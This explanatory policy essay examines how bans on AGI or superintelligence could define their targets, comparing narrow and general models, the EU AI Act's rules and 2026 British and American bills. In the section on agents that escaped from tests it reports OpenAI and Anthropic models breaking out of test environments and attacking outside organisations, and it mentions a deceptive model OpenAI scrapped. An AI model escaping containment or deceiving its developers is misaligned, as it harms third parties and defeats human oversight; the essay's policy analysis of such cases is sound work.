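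The campaign widened again in January 2026, when a coalition met in New Orleans to ratify the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which opposes a "race to replace" people in their jobs and relationships. Hardin (2026) lists faith groups, labour unions and conservative media figures among its backers. In September, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. A day later, in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls at the United Nations for coordination but said practical solutions were needed.

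### Can the scheme hold its line?

Aguirre acknowledges that autonomy, generality and intelligence are all matters of degree. He says that a strongly autonomous system can do "many-step tasks", but doesn't specify how many steps. Courts routinely apply vague standards, and his scheme puts the burden on developers to earn a safe harbour, so doubtful cases would tend to be decided cautiously. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer replies that society can absorb a court's mistake about murder and manslaughter, but perhaps not a mistake about AGI. Vagueness is therefore fairly harmless between RT-1 and RT-2, where an error puts someone through an unnecessary audit, but between RT-2 and RT-3 it could let through a system that the scheme is meant to stop.

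Bright-line limits are easy to apply but can become outdated. A reader of the lawyer's essay suggested banning the training of any model with more than 10^12 adjustable numbers, more than 10^25 FLOP of training, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. By March 2025, according to Aguirre, models were already scoring around 90%, so the rule would have banned new models no better than ones already on sale.

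Developers can also add autonomy after release, and customers will often pay them to. Aguirre's proposal addresses this by counting a system as strongly autonomous if someone "can easily" make it so, and as passive only if it stays passive under modest modification. This closes the loophole, but almost any expert-level general model becomes an agent once someone connects it to the right software. Nearly all of them would therefore fall in RT-3, including the passive "oracles" that Aguirre wants to keep legal. He suggests training models to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what to do. It is unclear whether either limitation would hold against someone determined to remove it, especially if the developer publishes the weights.

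The compute cap would become less useful every year, because better methods get the same ability from less computation. Aguirre acknowledges this and would let the international agency lower the cap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with a much lower cap. The same problem would affect Aguirre's liability scheme, which gives a safe harbour to any model trained with less than a tenth of the cap, whatever it can do. If AGI could ever be trained with that little computation, its developer would escape strict liability altogether. Legislators would have to lower or drop that threshold as well.

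Finally, if a law exempts AI built for a particular purpose, developers have an incentive to relabel a general model as a coding assistant or a research tool. Parts of Aguirre's liability rules are vulnerable to this. They treat a system as narrow partly because of what its maker designed it for, and as weak if it falls below expert level at the tasks for which it is "intended". A company could name an extremely hard task as the intended one, fail at it and claim the exemption. The tiers use a better test, how well the system performs at whatever it does best, and legislators should probably use that test throughout. The accounting rules also help, because a "medical" model distilled from a much larger one keeps the larger model's FLOP count.

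The lawyer expects companies to look for such gaps, as multinationals do in tax law. By the essay's loose estimate, multinationals get away with "maybe 80%" of what tax rules were meant to stop. The essay's remedy is to define measurable precursors, as nuclear inspectors do when they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, and to set penalties that companies can't write off as a business expense. Aguirre's caps and criminal penalties partly meet both requirements.

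Another reader, who works in Tokyo, suggested nearly the opposite. Japan's tax authority leaves some of its rules vague and punishes companies that obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, so companies stay further from the limits of what is allowed. An AI regulator with that much discretion could ignore labels entirely, but it would need a reputation for fairness that no AI regulator has had time to earn. The approach would also be hard to extend to a treaty, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other decide what the spirit of the agreement requires.

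## Narrow jobs done by specialised and by general models

Aguirre's claim that people would lose "surprisingly little" by giving up AGI depends partly on which systems do useful work now. If specialised models predict protein shapes and forecast the weather, a ban on general-purpose AI would not affect those benefits. But companies increasingly use general models for narrow jobs, and a hospital that relies on one could lose it or, more likely, miss out on better versions.

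### Proteins, weather and mammograms

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory often took a year or more. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It first looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change at one has to make up for a change at the other. A neural network combines this kind of evidence to predict the position of each atom and estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is.

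*Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes a network trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories had solved over about fifty years. The researchers then added some 350,000 sequences whose structures the network had predicted. In a blind competition in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or write a computer program because its training data contained no ordinary prose.

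*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and that over 3 million researchers have used the database. It cites an independent analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental structures. Some of that gap may exist because productive laboratories adopted the software sooner. Scientists have also used AlphaFold to work out the shape of the main protein in "bad" cholesterol, which should help drug designers, and to study honeybee immunity. Hassabis and Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. This is the developers' own account of their success, and it doesn't include an approved drug, but few general-purpose models have a comparable scientific record.

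Specialised AI has also succeeded at weather forecasting. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a DeepMind model trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the step until it has a ten-day forecast. This takes under a minute on one chip. The model was more accurate than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which solves physical equations on a supercomputer, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. It still needs conventional software to turn observations into a starting point. Since February 2025, the European Centre has run its own specialised AI model alongside its physics-based forecasts.

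Specialised medical AI has done well in a trial on real patients. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which software rated the scans and sent most of them to a single radiologist. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists in the software group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

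Nearly every proposed ban would leave all of these systems legal. They also all do jobs that have a large archive of measurements and a clear way to score an answer, which many other jobs lack. For example, a forecast can be checked the next day, but nobody has an archive of 170,000 correctly handled legal disputes.

### Diagnosis with a general model

Tests of medical AI have usually given the model a full description of the patient and a choice of answers. This is unrealistic. As Dominic King of Microsoft AI said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." In October 2026, his team published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that has to gather the evidence itself.

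*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the design. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and releases a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the published case doesn't include a requested test, this model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the final diagnosis against the published one. Physicians checked 508 of the released findings and agreed that none had leaked the answer.

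MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of these very hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Generalist physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The comparison somewhat favours the AI because the physicians worked alone, while in practice such hard cases go to specialists or teams. A simulation also can't show whether patients would do better, and newer models may have been trained on some of the published cases. A planned study at a Boston hospital will compare the system's assessments with those of physicians who see the same patients. The basic finding is probably still sound, since epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a separate study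 in which OpenAI's o1, an older general-purpose model, also beat physicians on real emergency cases.

MAI-DxO does one job, but it runs on a general-purpose model. Its "orchestrator" is a set of instructions and software that gets a single language model to play five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for mistakes. Microsoft tried the orchestrator with models from several companies. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, gives results for three of them on the very hard cases:

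| Model | Alone | With the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 87% |

On the emergency cases, the orchestrator added almost nothing to the performance of GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. Most of the system's skill therefore comes from the general model. The orchestrator helped the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash a lot, but that model still did worse with the orchestrator than GPT-5 did without it.

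A ban on training new general models wouldn't necessarily switch MAI-DxO off. Scher and colleagues, for example, would let people keep using existing models. The loss to patients would depend on when the ban took effect. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 49% on its own, and o3, released less than a year later, scored 79% on its own. A ban between the two releases would have prevented a large gain in diagnostic skill. With the orchestrator set for maximum accuracy, o3 reached 85.5%, and a year of further progress has added perhaps one or two points. The two versions of the study may not be strictly comparable, and a benchmark leaves less room for improvement as scores rise. Even so, a ban in mid-2025 would have made very little difference to accuracy on these particular cases.

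Early evidence suggested that a purely medical model might not be able to do the same work. In 2023 Microsoft researchers, again led by Nori, gave GPT-4 carefully designed prompts, and it scored 90.2% on a standard set of medical exam questions. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model given extra medical training, had scored 86.5%. A model that talks to patients must understand almost anything a person might say, and developers have so far achieved that only by training on very broad collections of text.

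Microsoft is working with the Mayo Clinic on what Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* calls a frontier model "designed specifically for healthcare". A regulator would find it hard to classify, because its purpose is narrow but a frontier model that reads medical records and talks to patients could probably do many other things. Microsoft AI announced the diagnosis results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and its name for this goal adds to the confusion. Сизов reports that the company defines medical superintelligence as outperforming the strongest human-led health systems at medical reasoning and at coordinating care. A system that did only this would be superhuman in one field, so most proposals to ban superintelligence ought not to cover it, despite the name.

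### Mathematics

The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from Claude, a general-purpose model. Two years earlier, specialised systems had led the field. In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and finished one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. AlphaProof, though specialised, included a pretrained language model. In 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, solved five problems in ordinary English within the contest's four and a half hours.

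Lean, which checked the proof, is extremely narrow software. It applies fixed logical rules and learns nothing, so mathematicians can trust the proof without trusting Claude. A ban would leave the checker legal, but a checker can't come up with a proof. A specialised prover might eventually have found this one, though after 2024 progress came mostly from general models.

### Training compute

A regulator who can't tell narrow models from general ones by their uses might try training compute, which does separate AlphaFold from GPT-4. Jumper and colleagues trained the main AlphaFold model for about eleven days on 64 of Google's AI chips (128 cores), with each chip capable of 123 trillion operations a second. That would be 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP at full speed, or about 3 × 10^21 at a more realistic 40% of full speed. The lower number is some fifteen times Aguirre's figure but less than a thousandth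 of what he estimates for GPT-4.

It doesn't work for the largest biological models. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, learned from billions of protein sequences by filling in parts that the developers had hidden. Hayes and colleagues, who describe it in *Simulating 500 Million Years of Evolution with a Language Model* (2025), used it to design a glowing protein quite unlike any known natural one. They report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, predicts the next letter of DNA in much the way that a chatbot predicts the next word. Brixi and colleagues (2025), in *Genome Modeling and Design Across All Domains of Life with Evo 2*, trained its largest version, with 40 billion weights, on 9.3 trillion letters. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per weight for each letter, so the total is:

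6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The same rule gives a figure for Llama 3 8B, a small general-purpose model that Meta released in 2024. It has 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion pieces of text.

| Model | Field | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | 3 × 10^21 |
| GraphCast | Weather | At most 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | General | 3 × 10^23 |
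| Llama 3 8B | General | 7 × 10^23 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | General | 2 × 10^25 |

Evo 2 therefore took about three times as much computation to train as Llama 3 8B, which can chat, summarise documents and write simple programs. No single computation threshold separates the narrow models in the table from the general ones. Aguirre's cap would not affect any of the eight. A much lower cap, such as the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, could apply to ESM3 and Evo 2 unless it included an exemption for biology.

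Such an exemption would carry a risk, because a model that designs useful proteins or genomes might also help someone design dangerous ones. President Biden's 2023 order treated biology more strictly than other fields for this reason. Its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold, and ESM3 used ten times that amount. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. A ban on general-purpose models would not cover dangerous narrow models like these, so governments would need separate rules for them.

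### Tools, agents and services

People were arguing about whether tools could replace more autonomous AI well before these systems existed. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had overlooked a safer design in preparing for AI agents. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out the best route, shows it to the driver along with some alternatives, and leaves the driver to choose. A far more intelligent system could do the same with any question, calculating which action best served some aim and explaining the calculation without taking the action. Karnofsky also expected developers to build such tools before agents, since people normally want to see what software recommends before they let it act.

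Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*. He argued that Google Maps is safe because a route is simple and the driver knows what makes one good. A plan for developing a new drug, for example, would have far too many consequences to display. The software would have to select the ones people care about, which would require a good grasp of human values. Teaching a machine those values was the same problem that made agents dangerous. Asking a person to approve a plan is also not much of a safeguard if they can't evaluate it.

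Karnofsky was right that AI tools would come before agents. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it only answered questions, and hundreds of millions of people found it useful in that form. The Boston study of MAI-DxO closely follows his idea of a tool, as patients will get their normal care while the system's recommendations go to the researchers. But the leading models were only tools for a short time, as the agent Auto-GPT appeared about four months after ChatGPT.

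Yudkowsky's reply has held up less evenly. Language models have learned a good deal from ordinary text about what matters to people, and they can usually identify the consequences of a plan that a reader would want to know. This part of the problem turned out to be easier than he suggested. Getting a model to act reliably on that knowledge is harder, as OpenAI found with the deceptive model it scrapped in October 2026. His doubts about human approval apply only in some fields. Lean could verify the Riemann proof, though nobody could check it by reading it. A doctor can judge whether a suggested blood test makes sense. There is no equivalent of Lean for a company's ten-year strategy, and the manager who approves it may be relying on trust.

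The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen accepted that tool AIs might be safer than agents but doubted they would last. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons. The first is that a system that has to wait for a person to approve each action is slower and more expensive than one that acts on its own, so firms that insist on approval will lose to competitors that don't. The second is that agency makes a system more intelligent because, unlike a pure tool, an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up.

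Events since 2016 have mostly supported Gwern's argument. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to decide how much work a problem needs and when to use other software, and coding agents that edit and test programs have become a major product. MAI-DxO is mildly agentic, since it chooses what evidence to gather. A legal market in general-purpose tools would therefore put steady pressure on a ban's rule against agents.

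AlphaFold is the exception. Five years after its release, it still takes a sequence and returns a structure, and no more autonomous competitor has displaced it. This is probably because biologists spend far more time on experiments than on deciding whether to run AlphaFold again, so automating that decision would save them little time. An agent can also call AlphaFold as one step in a longer project, and the pressure towards autonomy that Gwern describes then applies to the system managing the project. Specialised tools with a fixed input and output therefore look fairly stable, and general-purpose tools much less so.

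In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI would continue to develop as a collection of services rather than as a single general agent. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or developing new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including automating AI research, but no component would need long-term goals of its own. A service could have broad knowledge despite its narrow task. A good translator, for example, has to know about law, cooking and football. Drexler accepted that someone might build a general agent anyway, but thought people would have less reason to want one if cheap, capable services were widely available.

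MAI-DxO looks like a small version of the world Drexler described, with five roles, a bounded job and a person who decides what to do with the answer. However, one general model fills all five roles. Developers found it cheaper to train one large model and reuse it across services than to train a new model for each. Drexler was right that people would buy AI by the task, but many of those tasks now run on a few models that can also power agents. A law that protected "services" would also protect those models, unless it controlled who could run them without the software that limits them to one job.

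Drexler's model suggests how an economy could keep improving under a ban. Engineers could build better services on existing models, as Microsoft did when its orchestrator raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by more than 20 points without new training. The underlying model would limit these gains. Work that depends on language and judgement would therefore improve more slowly than it would without a ban, while specialised models of proteins and weather could keep advancing. Russell's estimate of the value at stake assumes that AI can raise output in nearly every kind of work, so much of that value depends on work where a ban would slow improvement.

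## The EU AI Act's legal definition of general-purpose AI

The European Union has already defined general-purpose AI in an enforceable law. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, allows companies to build and sell general-purpose models if they keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Every developer has to work out whether its model is general-purpose, as it would under a ban, but the consequences of a mistake are much less serious under the Act.

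### Which models count

Article 3(63) of the Act calls a model general-purpose if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many different products. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a company can't avoid the rules by selling a general model as a research tool, though it might be able to under Aguirre's liability rules.

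The definition applies to the model inside a product. Microsoft's MAI-DxO only diagnoses patients, but a model such as GPT-5 is still general-purpose when it runs inside it, and OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, has to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A ban that also applied to models could stop new general-purpose ones without requiring regulators to classify every product that uses one.

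The Act doesn't specify how many tasks count as a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that listing the tasks isn't feasible and offer a rough test instead. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

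The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. At six operations per weight for each token of text, it is enough for about 17 trillion tokens. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that an earlier draft suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and research nonprofits, which it didn't think the law should cover.

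The guidelines include worked examples. All the models below took 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold.

| What the model does | Output passes the test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on broad internet data | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, if it does little else well |
| Sharpens or repairs images | Yes | No, if it does little else well |
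| Composes music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes | No, if it does little else well |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather | No | No |

Exceptions also exist below the threshold, where a model counts as general-purpose if it can competently do many tasks. The test gives a quick provisional answer, but disputed cases depend on the Act's vague wording.

The test appears to sort all eight real models considered here correctly, provided the Commission doesn't treat DNA as a kind of text, as it does computer code. GPT-3, Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 pass both the compute and language parts, while AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast fail both. Training compute alone couldn't separate Evo 2 from Llama 3 8B, but Evo 2 generates DNA and ESM3 generates proteins, so both should fail the language part.

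Microsoft's planned healthcare model would be a harder case, because it would almost certainly pass both parts, but Microsoft could still argue that the model was only good at medicine. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the definition.

Even if the courts uphold this threshold, it is too low for a ban on AGI. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, exceeds it, and few campaigners want to outlaw models that weak. A ban also has to distinguish acceptable general-purpose models from unacceptable ones.

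### The most capable models

The Act imposes extra safety duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about half of Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they will often have to give notice before training ends. Their compute estimates can be off by up to 30%. A ban based on a compute cap would need similar advance notice, and the EU has at least shown that legislators can write such a requirement.

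The developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a weak model could submit test results showing that the model was far less capable than the leading ones. The company bears the burden of proof and must meet the extra duties while it waits for a decision. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption, because the company would still have to keep checking that they worked. A company that wins its case must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

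The Commission can also add models trained with less computation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio. The power to add models would be useful for a model like DeepSeek-R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests in early 2025 although it was trained with less than half the threshold computation.

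The class has no fixed level of ability. The European Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve, which makes sense for a law meant to supervise whichever models are leading. A ban using the same standard would prohibit any new model as good as the best existing one, freezing AI at the level it had reached when the law took effect. That could work for a pause, but the standard doesn't identify superintelligence. The bills of 2026 try to identify it by describing what the system can do.

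The EU's method of counting computation also has gaps. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's unpublished answers, the EU counts the computation used to generate the answers but not the computation used to train the large model. A company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and distil it into one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would stay under the threshold unless the Commission added it to the class. Aguirre's rules would count the computation used to train both models. The EU also leaves out exploratory research that teaches people how to train models more efficiently, which is the work that supporters of a research ban most want to stop. The Commission can change the threshold as methods improve, but only after that research has been done.

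### Models that someone else modifies

When a company further trains another developer's model, the Commission treats it as the maker of a new model only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the extra training took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For GPT-4, a third would be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take a thousand H100s more than six months at 40% of full speed. A hospital that trains such a model on its own X-rays would use far less computation.

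If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. A company that exceeds the limit with a systemic-risk model takes on the extra safety duties itself.

This spares small businesses a lot of paperwork, and the Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test. It would be a poor test for a ban, because the amount of training in a modification is a weak guide to its effect. Auto-GPT involved no further training, and removing a model's safeguards often takes very little. The EU's rule is stronger when the original developer makes the change, because the Commission then regards the result as the same model and the developer has to keep assessing its risks.

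### Research and models kept in-house

The Act contains two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model before its developer markets it or puts it into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The July 2026 amendments kept both exemptions, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

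The Act regulates products and mostly leaves research alone, which is nearly the opposite of the priorities in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A research ban modeled on the Act would have to remove or greatly narrow the Act's research exemptions.

A narrower exemption would still have to define the research it protects, and the Act doesn't define "scientific research". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, suggests borrowing from the EU's chemicals law, which treats work as scientific if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. Under that law, trials in a pilot plant count as product development. By analogy, a lab that trains a small model to misbehave to study the causes is probably doing science, while one that finds a way to use its training chips more efficiently is developing a product.

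Pistillo accepts that this comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, so a project's size can't determine whether it counts as scientific research. Its purpose can't always determine this either, since a general discovery about learning may end up in a commercial model, as the method behind the 1956 draughts program did. A ban that exempted safety research would face the same difficulty, and companies would have a strong reason to describe their work as safety research.

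The Act's research exemptions also cause trouble for academics. Researchers often publish a model so that others can check their results, but publication may bring it under the rules for products. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) calls the lack of specific rules for such publication a serious problem. It also notes that some commentators would count the work of a corporate unit such as Google Health as scientific research. An exemption meant for universities could therefore protect large companies while leaving some academics subject to the product rules.

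It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only in-house. The Commission thinks it does if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo argues that the law may go further, because its preamble treats a model as on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. A coding agent that a lab's engineers use every day might qualify. But the Act defines putting into service as use "in the Union", so an American lab might avoid the Act by keeping the agent in California. Pistillo responds that the Act might still apply if the lab's European staff used what the agent produced.

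This gap matters more for superintelligence than for ordinary products, because a company could use a powerful system to design its successor without selling either. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and METR found in 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. The Act also excludes AI systems that serve only military or national security purposes. A ban with that exclusion would still let governments build the prohibited systems for those purposes.

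### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new general-purpose models had legal duties for a year before the Commission could punish breaches, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand information, evaluate models and order companies to reduce risks since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $30 billion in annual sales could therefore be fined up to $900 million, but it might pay that if it expected to build AGI first. The Commission's power to recall a model from the European market may worry companies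 more, although it would do little to deter a developer that doesn't plan to sell there.

The AI Office is small for this job. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A regulation that took effect on 10 August lets the Commission appoint independent experts to help evaluate models. The regulation also sets out how developers must provide access and how companies can defend themselves before a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

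Legislators amended the Act just before enforcement began. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, in force since 27 July 2026. They delay the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, by 12 or 16 months, but don't roll back anything already in force. They also prohibit two more practices, both involving sexual imagery, and National Law Review reports that the AI Office gained sole supervision of certain systems built on general-purpose models. The EU postponed rules that apply largely to narrow AI but kept those for general-purpose models on schedule. This is mild evidence that economic pressure doesn't always weaken the rules on general-purpose AI first, though the Act's rules on general-purpose models cost companies far less than a ban would.

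### The agents that escaped from tests

The AI Office soon had a difficult case when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to makers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control the same day.

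In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Four months after enforcement began, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company over the escapes.

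The companies' best defence is probably the testing exemption in Article 2(8). Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers think that puts them beyond the Act's reach. The Commission could answer that an agent attacking real organisations is operating in real-world conditions, which the exemption doesn't cover. But the Act describes a real-world testing plan as a document with objectives, a method and a set duration, and nobody planned these attacks. A court could reasonably decide either way.

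The Commission would have a stronger argument if the models were already on sale. It considers a model's life to begin with its main pretraining run, and it expects developers of systemic-risk models to assess the risks continuously from then on. It also counts cyberattacks among the serious incidents they must report. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails for unreleased models, the AI Office may be unable to act against careless testing until a company releases the model, which would be too late for a system that could escape and cause a catastrophe.

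## The American and British bills of 2026 to ban superintelligence

The EU's AI Act regulates the most capable models but lets companies keep making them. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed to make building superintelligence a crime. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced theirs on 3 September and introduced it in Congress on 23 September. A court would have to apply the bills' definitions before sending anyone to prison, so their exact wording matters much more than the wording of the open letters did.

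### Two versions of the American definition

Sanders and Casar first proposed making it illegal to develop or deploy a system that met either of two tests. A system would meet the first if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it so that they did. It would meet the second if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which included overthrowing or undermining the US government.

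The sponsors seem to have raised the bill's threshold before introducing it. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first test now covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and that the second covers the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) also describe systems that exceed human abilities rather than match them. This change moves the first test from something like AGI towards superintelligence in the usual sense, though "most" domains is still a good deal less than all.

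### Models already on sale

Under the original wording, a prosecutor could have argued that companies were already selling superintelligence. By late 2026 Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and MAI-DxO, which runs on general-purpose models, had diagnosed very hard cases more than twice as accurately as generalist physicians. Coding agents were editing and testing programs with little supervision. Mathematics, medicine and programming alone are arguably "a broad range". METR found that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but this would do little for a developer's defense, because a broad range needn't include every task.

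The phrase about easy modification would make the developer's position worse, because a model could fall short of the definition at release and meet it after another company wrote software around it. Microsoft's orchestrator, for example, made Gemini 2.5 Flash much better at diagnosis without any new training.

A remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would help a prosecutor argue that the company's Astra model falls under the ban. On the day that Sanders and Casar announced the ban, Brockman said that Astra could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is fairly close even to the newer wording of the bill. Brockman may have meant something looser, and executives have commercial reasons to talk up a product.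 They would presumably stop making such remarks if the bill became law, so a regulator couldn't rely on developers to announce that their systems met its definition.

Current models are probably not covered by the newer wording if the law compares them with experts in each field, but this depends on how a regulator divides up human work. Suppose it runs ten tests each in mathematics, programming and management, and a model beats people on every mathematics and programming test but no management test. The model wins 20 tests out of 30, so it is illegal. If the regulator had used thirty management tests, the same model would have won 20 out of 50 and stayed legal. The comparison group matters too, since the best models would beat a typical adult at far more tasks than they would a specialist. A workable law would have to name the tests and the comparison group, or let a regulator name them.

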